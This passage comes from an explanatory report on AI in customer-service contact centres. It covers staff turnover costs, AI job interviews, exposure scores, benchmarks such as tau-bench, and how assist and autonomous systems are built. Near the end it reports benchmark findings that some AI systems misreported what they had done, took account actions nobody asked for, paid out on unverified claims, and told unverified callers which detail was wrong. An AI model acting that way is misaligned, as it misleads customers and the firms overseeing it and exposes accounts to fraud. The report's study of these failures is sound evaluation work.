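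Outsourcers have higher turnover than other centres but don't necessarily lose more money to it. Based on the 2004 figures, replacing staff cost about $1,530 a year per seat at an outsourcer (51% of $3,000) and about $1,680 in a centre serving large businesses (28% of $6,000). In an older estimate from Connections Magazine's *Training's Impact on Turnover*, each leaver cost outsourcers $3,420 and firms that run their own centres $7,994. Centres that train people for longer have lower turnover, but each departure costs them more.

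### A worked example

If a large centre loses 40% of its representatives a year and each departure costs $15,000, replacing staff costs $6,000 per seat each year. At the 2004 survey's averages of 33% and $4,300, it costs about $1,400. An investment in AI that looks clearly worthwhile at $6,000 per seat may therefore look doubtful at $1,400.

Turnover also raises the share of beginners on the staff. If the centre stays the same size and everyone is equally likely to leave, however long they have worked there, the share of staff with less than a given length of service is 1 − e^(−exit rate × time in years). With a 40% exit rate, the share with under six months' service is 1 − e^(−0.4 × 0.5), or about 18%. With a 10% exit rate, it is about 5%.

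If representatives resolve 25% fewer issues during ramp-up, the centre loses a quarter of that share of its capacity:

| Yearly exit rate | Length of ramp-up | Staff in ramp-up | Capacity lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Six months | 18% | 4.5% |
| 40% | Three months | 10% | 2.4% |
| 40% | Two months | 6% | 1.6% |
| 10% | Six months | 5% | 1.2% |

A tool that got new representatives up to speed in two months instead of six would give a centre of 100 people the equivalent of about three more representatives. If new representatives already take only three months, the same tool would add the equivalent of less than one. In the 2004 survey, managers estimated that reaching proficiency took 11 weeks at outsourcers and 21 in telecommunications and financial services, so the value of faster learning varies a lot between centres. In Australia, 45% of new representatives now get up to speed in under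 eight weeks, while more than a quarter need over 12.

A new agent who does 25% less work for six months produces a month and a half less output, worth $5,000 at a salary of $40,000. If the $15,000 already includes this loss, adding the 4.5% of lost capacity to the $6,000 counts it twice. Widely quoted figures differ on whether they include lost productivity. Verint includes it in its $20,000, but Sharpen says its range of $10,000 to $20,000 leaves it out.

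The formula fits established centres quite well. In the global survey, typical turnover was 15% in countries with stronger labour regulation, such as Germany and Sweden. The formula predicts that 14% of staff there would have less than a year's service, and managers reported 16%. For Canada, Ireland, the UK and the US, it predicts 22% and managers reported 21%. It doesn't fit the industrialising countries, where it predicts 21% and managers reported 38%. Centres in India and Brazil were growing fast, and a growing centre hires people for new jobs as well as to replace leavers.

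The assumption that staff are equally likely to leave at any tenure is wrong for the first weeks. In the Philippine hiring experiment, about 18% of people who started a job had left within a month, while the formula predicts about 3% at a 40% exit rate. For a given yearly turnover, early departures slightly reduce the share of beginners, because someone who quits in week three is a beginner for only three weeks. If 18% of newcomers left in the first month and total turnover stayed at 40%, about 16% of staff would have less than six months' service, rather than the 18% the formula gives. The firm has still paid to recruit and train the people who quit, and a tool that helps new staff get up to speed faster can't recover that money.

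### How turnover could favour AI

Contact centres with high turnover have more beginners. In the example, a centre with 40% turnover has almost four times as many as one with 10%. An assist tool is therefore more useful to the high-turnover centre, provided that beginners gain more from it than experienced staff do, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues found at the software company.

When experienced representatives leave, their knowledge goes with them, one consultant told Customer Experience Dive. A firm can keep some of it by training a model on their conversations or by having software draft help articles from the cases they solved. But centres with high turnover, which most need to preserve knowledge, have fewer experienced representatives to learn from. Under the same assumptions, 30% of representatives at a centre with 40% turnover have more than three years' service, compared with 74% at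 a centre with 10% turnover.

Turnover also lets a firm shrink its staff without dismissing anyone. If a centre with 100 representatives stops hiring, it has about 67 left after a year at 40% turnover, or 90 at 10%. The real decline would be somewhat slower, because the newest staff leave most often and a centre that stops hiring soon has no new staff. Managers who expect an autonomous system to take over some contacts can therefore reduce staff by not replacing people who leave. Turnover helps in the same way with offshoring, a better phone menu or any other change that reduces the number of people needed, so it doesn't favour AI in particular.

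### Hotels, restaurants and IT departments

Hotels and restaurants lose a larger share of their staff each year than contact centres do, yet they are among the industries that use AI least, according to the Census survey. This suggests that turnover is not a strong reason to adopt AI.

The comparison with restaurants and hotels isn't entirely fair. Most restaurants are small firms, which use less AI anyway. Their new staff probably also reach normal speed sooner than someone who has to diagnose faults in accounting software, so each departure costs less. Most importantly, a language model can't clean a room or carry plates. Answering questions and changing bookings, the hotel work most like a contact centre's, is a small part of what a hotel does.

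IT, software engineering and marketing use AI about as much as customer service, and in some surveys more, but they are not known for new staff quitting within weeks. High turnover is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a firm to use a lot of AI. It makes a useful tool more valuable, but only if the tool can do the work.

### Better pay and better jobs

A firm with high turnover could also try to keep its staff. Batt and colleagues found turnover of 25% a year at centres that trained people well, paid them relatively well and let them use their judgement, compared with 45% at centres run like a production line. Customer Experience Dive, citing a company that sells software and data to contact centres, reports that centres with the highest customer satisfaction often have turnover of 10% or less.

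Higher pay costs more than it saves through lower turnover, at least on the 2004 figures. Turnover was 17% in unionised centres and 33% in comparable centres without a union. At $4,300 per leaver, the lower rate saved about $690 per job a year. But union members earned 17.8% more than comparable workers, or nearly $6,000 a year on the average salary at the time. Even at $15,000 per leaver, the saving would be only $2,400. The two groups differed in more than pay, and good staff bring other benefits, such as fewer repeat contacts. Still, a manager who counted only replacement costs would have had little reason to raise wages, which may be why turnover has stayed high for so long.

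Changes to schedules and supervision need not cost as much. The 2004 survey found quit rates of about 11% at centres where at least 30% of staff took part in problem-solving groups, compared with 16% elsewhere, but other differences between centres, such as the kind of customers they serve, could explain some or all of the gap. *Does Working from Home Work?* (2015), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, reports a well-known randomised trial, which avoids this problem. Ctrip, a Chinese travel agency, let randomly chosen volunteers from its call centre work from home for nine months. They quit about half as often as the volunteers who stayed in the office, and their performance rose by 13%.

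So firms had an alternative to AI. Some may not have used it because home working and problem-solving groups make a team harder to supervise closely, which is how many centres control quality. AI could also appeal to managers because it promises savings on every contact, not only when someone leaves. Labour made up a median of 70% of total costs in the global survey, so even a small cut in the time spent on each contact would save a lot of money. That appeal would be just as strong in a centre with little turnover.

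### AI interviews for customer service jobs

AI can also make it cheaper to replace people. From March to June 2025, Jabarian and Henkel ran an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm owned by the outsourcer Teleperformance. PSG hires customer service representatives in the Philippines for American and European companies. Of 70,884 applications, 67,056 were eligible, and the researchers randomly assigned these to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two.

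The AI interviewer was a voice agent, which converts the applicant's speech into text, uses a language model to compose the next question, and reads it aloud. It introduced itself as an AI and followed the same guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics, from willingness to commute to previous experience. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test and decided whether to make an offer.

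| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Still employed after a month, as a share of those who started | 82% | 82% |

The first three rows are shares of all applicants in each group. Applicants with an AI interviewer were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start and 17% more likely to still be there after a month. Of the PSG recruiters surveyed, 48% had expected AI interviews to lower retention and only 13% had expected them to raise it.

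The last row, calculated from the paper's counts, shows that recruits interviewed by the AI were no more likely to stay once they had started. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, a summary from the university where Jabarian works, reports that those who started the job were 6% more likely to stay at least 30 days. In the paper, that 6% applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never turned up. The gain came from more people getting offers and more of them starting.

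Recruiters may have made more offers because the AI interviews covered more ground. In the transcripts, half of the AI interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. Human recruiters were more likely to end an interview early when an applicant didn't meet some requirement. Recruiters also gave slightly higher scores to applicants whom the AI had interviewed, which might mean they were more lenient with interviews they hadn't conducted themselves. If so, the additional hires should have been worse, but they stayed as often as the others. A revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), also reports no decline in the productivity of the workers hired. The paper discloses that Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at PSG after the experiment.

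The system failed in 7% of AI interviews, and 5% of applicants refused to continue with an AI. AI interviews took place sooner, but recruiters took longer to review them, so the median time from application to first day rose from 19 to 22 days. When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI, and they had somewhat lower test scores than those who picked a human. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up study of the same applicants, which used a model to show that weaker candidates can lose out if firms treat this choice as a sign of ability.

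AI saves little on the interviews themselves. In a low-wage country, Jabarian and Henkel put the cost of a human interview at about $2.48 and of an AI interview at $1.30 to $3.03, depending on the vendor, plus a $10,000 set-up fee. At the highest price, AI never pays for itself there. PSG needed about 22 applicants for every representative still employed after a month when humans did the interviews, and between 18 and 19 when AI did. Even if every applicant had a full interview, interviewing would cost about $54 per representative kept with human interviewers and $24 with AI at its lowest price. The jobs pay $280 to $435 a month, so training and paying a newcomer who leaves in the third week costs far more than the interviews.

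## Why support conversations suit language models

Besides staff turnover, the usual explanation for early adoption is that language models are good at answering customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make this case by describing a support chat as a series of "pattern-matching problems", in which the representative looks for the sequence of replies most likely to solve the issue.

### Pattern matching and tacit knowledge

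A language model can use patterns in many past conversations to infer a good next reply, without anyone writing a rule for it. For example, thousands of past chats might begin with a customer who can't log in, sometimes because caps lock is on and sometimes because of a forgotten password. A model trained on those chats gives a high probability to a question about caps lock, because that question often followed the complaint and often resolved it. The model also learns tone from these chats, since good representatives tend to add that everyone forgets to check.

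The right pattern also depends on the rest of the conversation. A customer of the software company might write that he can't track his employees' hours on business trips. If he said earlier that he has the premium version, the representative has to find the fault, but if he has the standard version, he needs an upgrade to get that feature.

Skilled representatives know more than their scripts contain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this idea of tacit knowledge from the philosopher Michael Polanyi (1966) and the economist David Autor's 2014 writing on computers and work. Computers took over tasks that people could reduce to rules, such as data entry and bookkeeping, but not the work that people do well without being able to explain how. Machine learning avoids this problem because it learns from examples instead of explanations, and people can give examples of things they can't explain.

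Contact centres have a very large supply of example conversations. The developer of the software company's assist tool trained a version of GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, on chats labelled with results such as handle time and whether the representative solved the issue. It also marked chats by representatives the company rated as top performers. The model can therefore learn to suggest the extra questions that the best representatives ask, even if those questions aren't in any manual.

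The argument is weaker for skills that leave no trace in the text. A Taobao representative may contact the seller or check another system before approving a refund, but the transcript shows only a pause and then an answer. A model trained on it has no record of the enquiry that justified the refund. Outcome labels can also mislead. The software company's tool had learned that phrases such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap" are associated with good results. Perhaps customers respond well to these phrases, or perhaps the representatives who write them are also better at solving problems, in which case copying the phrases achieves little.

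### Features of the work

Several features of customer support make it easier to automate or assist, the most basic being that the work happens in language. Chats and emails are already text, and software can transcribe phone calls, so a model can receive most of what the representative receives.

Many customers also ask similar questions. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI in Action*, a study of an assist tool at Taobao, that the platform received about 400,000 requests a day for after-sales chats in early 2024. Order problems such as returns, refunds and shipping fees made up 56.5% of all its customer service chats. Repetition gives a model many examples of each issue and spreads the cost of building the system over many contacts. But experienced representatives already handle common questions well, and the assist tool at the software company helped most with relatively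 rare problems. Repetition is therefore probably a better argument for autonomous systems than for assist tools.

A language model can follow a firm's written procedures, and the firm can check the model's replies against them. These procedures also made scripted chatbots possible, so this advantage is not specific to language models.

Stored results show which conversations went well, and in customer service they arrive quickly. A firm that changes its system can check ratings the same day and repeat contacts within days, whereas it may take years to learn whether AI advice on strategy was good. The feedback is incomplete, though. At Taobao, for example, most customers leave no rating.

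A single mistake usually does little harm, perhaps causing an unnecessary refund or a second message, so firms can experiment. The total harm can still be large. A system that gave wrong answers to 1% of 400,000 daily requests would mislead 4,000 customers a day. Software can also repeat one mistake to everyone who asks the same question, while a representative's misunderstanding affects only that person's customers. Some errors also make the firm legally liable.

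Finally, a person can take over, as happens when Taobao's chatbot can't resolve an issue. The software company's assist tool made no suggestion when it had too little training data for a situation, so the representative answered unaided. A firm can therefore start with the easiest contacts and add others later, provided the software can recognise the cases it should pass on.

Few of these features are unique to contact centres. Programmers also work in text, keep detailed records and get feedback when they run a test, often within seconds. Marketing departments produce text too, and a bad draft does little harm because someone can delete it. The features help explain why customer service adopted AI before manufacturing, but not why it would do so before IT, and the surveys suggest that it didn't. Contact centres do, however, have more repetitive work than other departments.

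### A late parcel and a disputed charge

Customer enquiries to the same contact centre can differ more than whole departments do. For example, one customer might write that a parcel due on Tuesday had not arrived by Thursday, while another might write to a bank that her father died in March and his card was charged $89 for a subscription in April.

| Feature | Late parcel | Charge on the father's account |
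|---|---|---|
| Form of the information | Text and a tracking number | Text, a death certificate and perhaps a will |
| Similar past cases | Very many | Few, and families differ |
| Written procedures | One | Several, for disputes, deaths and identity checks |
| Evidence of the outcome | A rating in minutes, a repeat contact in days | Perhaps a complaint months later |
| Cost of an error | A refund or another message | Money or private details in the wrong hands |
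| Human fallback | Any representative | A trained specialist |

For a language model, the wording is the easy part of handling a late delivery or a bereavement, because its training data contain many apologies and tactful messages of condolence.

The lookup is harder in the second case. One query to the courier's system returns the parcel's location and expected delivery date. For the disputed charge, the bank needs to know when the father authorised the subscription, whether anyone else holds the account jointly, and who is dealing with the estate. Some of this information may exist only on paper in a solicitor's office.

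The decision about the parcel might follow a single rule, such as a refund after five days, but the bank's procedures could conflict. For example, its rules on disputes might require the cardholder to confirm that he did not authorise the payment, while its rules on deaths require it to close the account immediately. Because the cardholder has died, nobody can provide the confirmation, and closing the account might cancel the dispute.

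An enquiry about a parcel needs almost no judgement, unless the parcel contains something like medicine or a wedding dress. When a customer dies and their daughter contacts the bank, staff have to decide whether she has the right to act for the estate, whether another relative might object, and how much paperwork to ask of her while she is mourning.

A system could therefore write an excellent message to the daughter and still get the decision wrong, and a reader couldn't tell from the message. A firm that tests its software by reading sample replies will tend to overrate it on this kind of contact. The firm might do better to let the software collect the documents and draft the messages, and have a specialist decide.

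### How exposed the occupation is

Economists use "exposure" for the extent to which AI could help with or perform the tasks in an occupation. An early and influential estimate comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. Six annotators judged which tasks would take at most half as long with access to a language model. Their judgments were forecasts, made before most people had used a language model at work.

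Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, used records of what people did with AI instead. This is the Microsoft study of Copilot conversations that ranked representatives among the occupations AI could help most, and its data run from January to September 2024. A language model matched each conversation to a list of 332 work activities, such as responding to customer inquiries. The score for an occupation adds up the following product over all its activities:

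covered (1 or 0) × completion rate × scope × weight

An activity counts as covered if it makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use. The completion rate is the share of conversations in which Copilot finished the user's task, scope is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of that kind of work, and the weight reflects how important the activity is to the occupation. Suppose a job consists of answering enquiries, weighted 0.6, and carrying boxes, weighted 0.4. If Copilot has a completion rate of 80% and a scope of 50% for enquiries, answering them contributes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. Carrying boxes contributes nothing, so the job scores 0.24. The researchers averaged two such scores, one based on users' goals and the other on Copilot's own actions.

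Information and record clerks, the group that includes customer service representatives, scored 0.33, the third highest of more than 90 groups. Media and communication workers scored 0.38, computer occupations 0.29, and home health aides and nursing assistants 0.04. The clerks' group also includes receptionists and hotel desk clerks, so 0.33 isn't a score for representatives alone. The scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the forecasts from 2023, so the two methods rank occupations in a broadly similar order.

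Part of the high score may come from the way people use chatbots. Users came to Copilot with questions, so it mostly provided information, explained and responded. This closely resembles a representative's job, whether or not the answers would satisfy a bank's customers. The data also come from a consumer chatbot in 2024, which could not open a customer's account or issue a refund.

The Anthropic Economic Index applies a similar method to conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model. According to Tomlinson and colleagues, its reports from 2026 added measures of success and exposure scores for occupations. People use Claude disproportionately for programming and mathematics, so counting conversations alone would understate its relevance to customer service.

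The US Bureau of Labor Statistics published its own ranking of occupations by exposure to AI with its employment projections for 2025–35. According to TechInformed, a trade publication, customer service representatives are among the 206 most exposed occupations. The Bureau combined three theoretical estimates with two measures of actual use, one from Claude and one from Copilot, so its ranking does not independently confirm the Copilot study.

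A high exposure score does not mean that employers have adopted AI, that its answers are correct or that jobs will disappear. Tomlinson and colleagues note that cash machines took over a core task of bank tellers, but the number of tellers rose because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* calls any effects on employment "highly uncertain". An exposure score also averages over all the tasks in an occupation, so the late parcel and the father's account would both count as responding to a customer inquiry.

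### Tests with simulated customers

Benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems, come closer to measuring whether software can resolve a contact. The best-known one for customer service is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), from Sierra, a company that sells autonomous systems. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. One language model plays the customer. The system under test talks to it, follows a written policy, and uses software tools to read and change a database of orders or bookings. The system passes if its messages contain the information the customer needed and the database ends up in the one correct state.

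In one shop task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one of these requests per delivered order, and the customer prefers whichever saves more money but wants to know both amounts. The system has to work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, state both figures, and process only the return.

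GPT-4o, then the best model, passed 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues also removed the written policy to see how much the models used it. Without it, GPT-4o's score fell to 56.8% on the shop tasks and 10.8% on the airline tasks. Shops have fairly similar rules on returns, so a model can often do the right thing from general knowledge. Airline baggage allowances vary by ticket and membership level, so a typical answer is often wrong.

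These results are now mostly out of date. In June 2025 Sierra released a successor, τ²-bench, which added technical support for mobile phones. The customer also has tools, for example to change a setting on their own phone. Sierra's 2026 update, *τ-knowledge*, reports that leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of the airline, shop and telecom tasks.

A harder test, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), replaced them in March 2026. It uses an imaginary bank with 698 internal documents and 97 tasks. The average task requires information from about 19 documents, and some of the tools appear only in those documents, so a system can't use them unless it finds the right page. The best result was 25.5%, from GPT-5.2. Later in the year, Sierra reported 37.4% for GPT-5.5. At the start of December 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max ranked first with 51.3% on the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*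 from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The best score had roughly doubled in nine months, although the testing arrangements may differ.

The best systems fail a similar share of tasks on HANDBOOK.md, another test of long company rulebooks, made by Surge AI. The highest score is 52.3%, for Claude Opus 5.5. The benchmark covers several kinds of business, not customer service in particular.

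Phone calls are harder for language models than text. Sierra's voice benchmark uses 278 of the same tasks with live speech, background noise and accents. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database* (2026), the best voice systems' scores rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, about four-fifths of what text systems achieved.

### Why one success is not enough

Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of repeated success, pass^k, the chance that a system completes the same task in all of k separate attempts. For a single task with c successes in n attempts, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k successful attempts divided by the number of ways to choose any k attempts:

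pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

If a system succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task, its pass^1 for that task is 75%. Its pass^4 is 21%, because 15 of the 70 possible groups of four attempts contain only successes. The benchmark averages these scores over all tasks.

A firm needs a system to be consistent as well as to have a good average pass rate. Suppose two systems each complete 60% of 100 tasks on average. System A completes the same 60 every time and always fails the other 40, while System B has a 60% chance on every task. If each task is attempted eight times, A completes 60% of tasks on all eight attempts, but B is expected to complete only 0.6^8, or 1.7%. The firm can send A the 60 kinds of request it handles and keep representatives for the rest, but it can't safely leave any kind of request to B.

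GPT-4o scored about 61% on the shop tasks when given one attempt, but under 25% when it had to succeed on all eight attempts. On the banking test, the best score for succeeding on all four attempts (pass^4) was 13.4% in March 2026. GPT-5.5 later reached 20.6%, a little over half of its single-attempt score.

Pass^k is easily confused with pass@k, which is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, a 2026 paper on customer service systems, mistakenly gives this definition for pass^k. System B would score 99.9% on pass@8. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can run several attempts and keep the one that works, but further attempts don't help a customer whose flight the system has already wrongly cancelled.

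### Flaws in the tests

Some of the early failures were due to errors in the benchmark. Researchers at Princeton University found mistakes in the airline tasks, including answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 tasks, and the best system completes 83.1% of them. GPT-4o's score of 35% in 2024 may therefore have understated its ability. *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version of the test, finds that invalid tasks remain after revisions and that the method of combining scores overrates some models.

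Simulated customers are another weakness. Shi and colleagues checked 194 conversations and found only four in which the simulated customer made an error that could have prevented success. But these customers don't use dialect or bad grammar, and they vary less in expertise than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulated customers with people on the 165 original tasks, with the same system answering, and found that the people behaved differently. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) calls simulated users unreliable stand-ins for people. The scores are better for comparing systems than for predicting how many real customers a system would satisfy.

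### Where systems go wrong

The failures on the banking benchmark resemble the difficulties with the father's account. About 23% of failed attempts involved poor searches or unfounded assumptions. For example, when a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many systems assumed she meant credit cards, although other accounts had bonuses too. About 14.5% of failures came from products whose terms affect one another.

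Another 5% came from doing things in the wrong order. One customer wanted to dispute a transaction and raise his credit limit, but the bank automatically refuses an increase while a dispute is pending. Many systems filed the dispute first because he had mentioned it first. In a further 4%, systems accepted customers' claims without checking them. One customer said the bank had approved all his disputes and asked for the money, and many systems paid, even though the bank's records had just shown one still under review.

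Such errors are more serious when the system has access to accounts, because it can make wrong changes as well as give bad advice. Sierra found that many models did everything the task required and then added a step nobody had asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute as well as ordering a replacement card. Customers may not notice a mistake. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o recommended the wrong lamp, and the simulated customer accepted it without checking its features.

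A model dealing with an angry customer has to work out which procedure to follow as well as what tone to take. When a simulated customer grew more frustrated, GPT-5.5 searched again for the bank's rules on escalation, while weaker models carried on with their original plan. Real customers may behave less predictably, and some react badly to software whatever it says.

These tests mostly leave out conflicting policies, because a benchmark needs one correct answer and its designers remove contradictions. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build customer service systems, acknowledges that real requirements are sometimes undocumented or contradict each other, and that it doesn't measure whether a system detects these problems. A score of 80% on consistent policies may therefore overstate performance at a firm whose refund rules differ between its website and its staff manual.

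### Reasoning and tools

"Pattern matching" fairly described the software company's tool in 2020, which read the conversation and suggested a reply or a link to a document, but it describes newer systems less well. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and with tools it can look up an order, read a policy and change an account. Its reply then depends on facts that appear in no past conversation.

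In the banking test, models without access to the bank's documents passed about 2% of tasks on average, so general patterns from training helped very little. With the documents available as searchable files, GPT-5.2 passed 11.6% of tasks with reasoning switched off and 25.5% with it on. When Shi and colleagues gave the models exactly the documents they needed, the best score was still only 39.7%, from Claude Opus 4.5, so finding the information was just part of the difficulty.

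Learned patterns still guide how a model reasons and searches. GPT-5.5 passed more tasks than GPT-5.2 with about half as many searches per task, because its queries were better targeted. But the advantage of contact centres has changed since 2020, when a large archive of labelled conversations was the valuable asset for a firm adopting an assist tool. Accurate procedures and reliable connections to order and account records probably matter more to a firm installing an autonomous system now, and a centre with years of transcripts may have neither.

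## How the systems in use work

A language model could write a polite reply that gives the wrong refund, so it needs accurate procedures and order records. Suppose a customer buys two jackets at $80 each with an offer of $20 off orders over $150, so she pays $140. She returns one and later opens a chat to ask where her $80 is. What the firm owes her depends on the terms of the offer. If the discount lapses once the order drops below $150, she has kept one jacket at full price and should get $60. If the firm splits the discount between the jackets, she should get $70. If it lets her keep the whole discount, she should get $80.

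### How an assist tool drafts a reply

An assist tool reads the chat as the messages arrive. It searches the firm's help articles for relevant passages, looks up the order, and gives the model the results along with the chat. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It lets the model use this month's offer terms even if its training ended a year ago. To work out the refund for the jacket, the model needs the order details, proof that the warehouse has received the return, and the article on items bought with an offer. If that article is missing, the model may well produce an amount anyway.

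Alibaba built Taobao's assist tool on its own Qwen models and trained it on past chats, order details and customer information. The tool shows two lines of text, a diagnosis and a solution, to the representative but not to the customer. For the jacket, they might read "Refund overdue on a returned item" and "Refund $60 and explain that the offer no longer applies". The representative can send a suggestion with one click, copy it into the chat box and edit it, or ignore it and write their own reply.

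Ni and colleagues recorded how representatives used these suggestions over four weeks in early 2024. Representatives used a suggestion in 21.5% of chats, and sent it unchanged about three times as often as they edited it. Of the representatives with access, 17.9% never used the tool, while 6.2% used it in every chat. They used it less when they were handling more chats at once, even though a ready-made reply ought to save the most time then. Perhaps checking a suggestion takes attention that a busy representative can't spare.

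Some tools tell representatives what to do and let them choose the wording. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (Bako, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Airbnb. The tool reads the reason for the contact, the staff notes and the transcript, with personal details removed. It then runs three to five searches, reads about six of the firm's 2,881 internal articles, and writes a list of steps with up to 15 quotations as evidence. An ordinary program compares each quotation with the article it cites and rejects any that don't match word for word, so the representative can check the advice against the firm's own text.

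Bako and colleagues tested the system on 132 past cases and used a different language model to mark the results. In 131 cases, the advice was equivalent to guidance that experienced staff had approved, and in 110 the quotations alone were enough to reconstruct the procedure. The system takes about 90 seconds per case, compared with eight or nine seconds for Airbnb's existing assistant. That is too slow for a customer waiting in a chat, but it may be fine for a case that staff work through later.

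### How the software learns from representatives

The software company's tool in 2020 learned good practice from labelled chats. A firm can also put good practice into the prompt, the instructions that a model reads before each conversation. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Brazilian digital bank Nubank does this for its autonomous systems. Nubank rewrites its staff procedures as ordered steps and adds prewritten replies for the model to adapt. The bank can correct one step without retraining a model, but a prompt contains only what somebody has managed to write down, so it omits much of good representatives' tacit knowledge.

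*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes how T-Tech, a Russian technology company, trains its software on what representatives do. The company first records every click, form and message in the program that guides staff through each procedure, and trains a small model to predict the next action. The model then proposes actions to representatives, who accept or correct them. Finally, a second model learns from those decisions to estimate how likely a representative is to accept an action, and the software acts alone only when the estimate is high enough. A new procedure takes about two weeks to reach this stage. An assist tool can therefore become autonomous gradually, starting with the actions that staff rarely correct.

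Representatives accepted 92% of the proposed transfers and 87% of the proposed clicks, but only 51% of the proposed messages. The lower rate for messages counts slightly against the idea that language models suit customer service because the work consists of language. However, personal preference or optional steps accounted for 37% of all rejections, and people are probably fussier about wording than about which button to press.

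Copying representatives' replies is still risky when those replies depend on records that the model can't see. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, measured this problem in T-Tech's support for a referral programme, which pays customers for bringing in friends. They checked 8,680 factual claims from 2,760 human replies against the articles and records available to the software. A quarter lacked full support, and about half of these gaps involved missing or incomplete customer records.

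T-Tech therefore changed what the model gets credit for in training. Leaving out a small bonus for searching and some penalties, the score for a reply is:

precision × (0.3 + 0.7 × coverage)

Precision is the share of the reply's claims that the evidence supports. Coverage is the share of the representative's verified claims that the model's reply also makes. Suppose a representative made four claims that the records confirm. A reply that makes only two of them scores 1 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.65. A reply that makes all four but adds four unsupported claims scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so unsupported claims lower the score more than omissions do.

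In a test on 500 real conversations, a judge model flagged 8.6% of the trained model's answers for unsupported claims or broken rules, compared with 13.6% for a version that had learned by imitating a stronger model. But the trained model met the customer's need in 71.5% of cases, while the other version did so in 80.4%.

### The jacket refund without a representative

An autonomous system first checks whether it is allowed to handle the chat. At Alibaba, only standard issues are eligible, so a late refund would probably qualify unless the customer also says that the item's zip cut her hand. The system then has to identify the customer. If she has signed in to the shop's app, her account is already attached to the chat, but a caller would have to give an order number and some personal details.

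Next, the system gathers information using functions, the software tools that read an order, search the articles or issue a refund. The model requests a function, reads the result, and either requests another or replies. For the jacket, it would fetch the order, the return record and the terms of the offer, and arrive at a refund of $60. Nubank combines lookups that always run together into a single function, so the model can't run them in the wrong order or drop a result halfway.

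Before any money moves, ordinary code should check the request against the firm's limits. It might check that the refund is no more than the customer paid, that the warehouse has the jacket, and that the amount is below the level at which a person must approve it. Code is used here because it applies a rule every time, while a model may overlook one in its prompt. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a working customer service system in which code limits the number of clarifying questions and decides when the software must hand over to a person. *PolicyGuide* (2026) adds a second model that never talks to the customer. It follows each request through the policy and allows a change to the account only when every condition is met.

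The payment system then issues the refund and returns a confirmation. Nubank requires every action to be safe to repeat, because a model may try again when a reply is slow or unclear, and a second request for the same refund should have no effect. The model reads the confirmation, tells the customer that $60 is on its way, and explains why it isn't $80.

If the customer accepts the reply, the system closes the chat. Otherwise it may hand her over to a person. Nubank's systems do this if a request falls outside their procedures, they can't retrieve the data, or confidence in the reply is low. At Taobao, a monitoring algorithm flags chats that are beyond the system's abilities or in which the customer seems frustrated, and the human supervisor can also step in earlier.

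Each step can introduce its own kind of error:

| Step | What could go wrong with the jacket |
|---|---|
| Sorting | "Still waiting" sends the chat to the procedure for late deliveries |
| Identifying the customer | The system opens an older order for a similar jacket |
| Retrieving the policy | The search returns last year's offer terms, which give $70 |
| Choosing an action | The model accepts the customer's figure of $80 |
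| Checking the limits | The limit applies to each payment but not to the total |
| Issuing the refund | The payment system is slow, the model tries again, and she gets $120 |
| Replying | The message promises $60, but the payment has failed |
| Closing | She stops replying, and the system records a success |

*VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) looked for such errors in 3,300 simulated phone calls to an imaginary bank, handled by 11 voice systems. It found at least 27 clear cases in which a system misreported what it had done or what the records showed. One system told the caller it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one, but it had only ordered the new card.

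Skipped steps were much more common in the hardest scenarios. The bank's policy required the systems to offer to freeze a lost card before replacing it. When the caller demanded a replacement without a freeze, the systems handled only one call in 33 correctly. They refused every caller who posed as a branch manager to get past the identity check, but they often told unverified callers which detail was wrong, which helps a fraudster guess again. Six of the 11 systems ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, so stronger models would probably fail less often. The study is therefore a better guide to the kinds of error than to how common they are now.

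### Articles, connections and permissions

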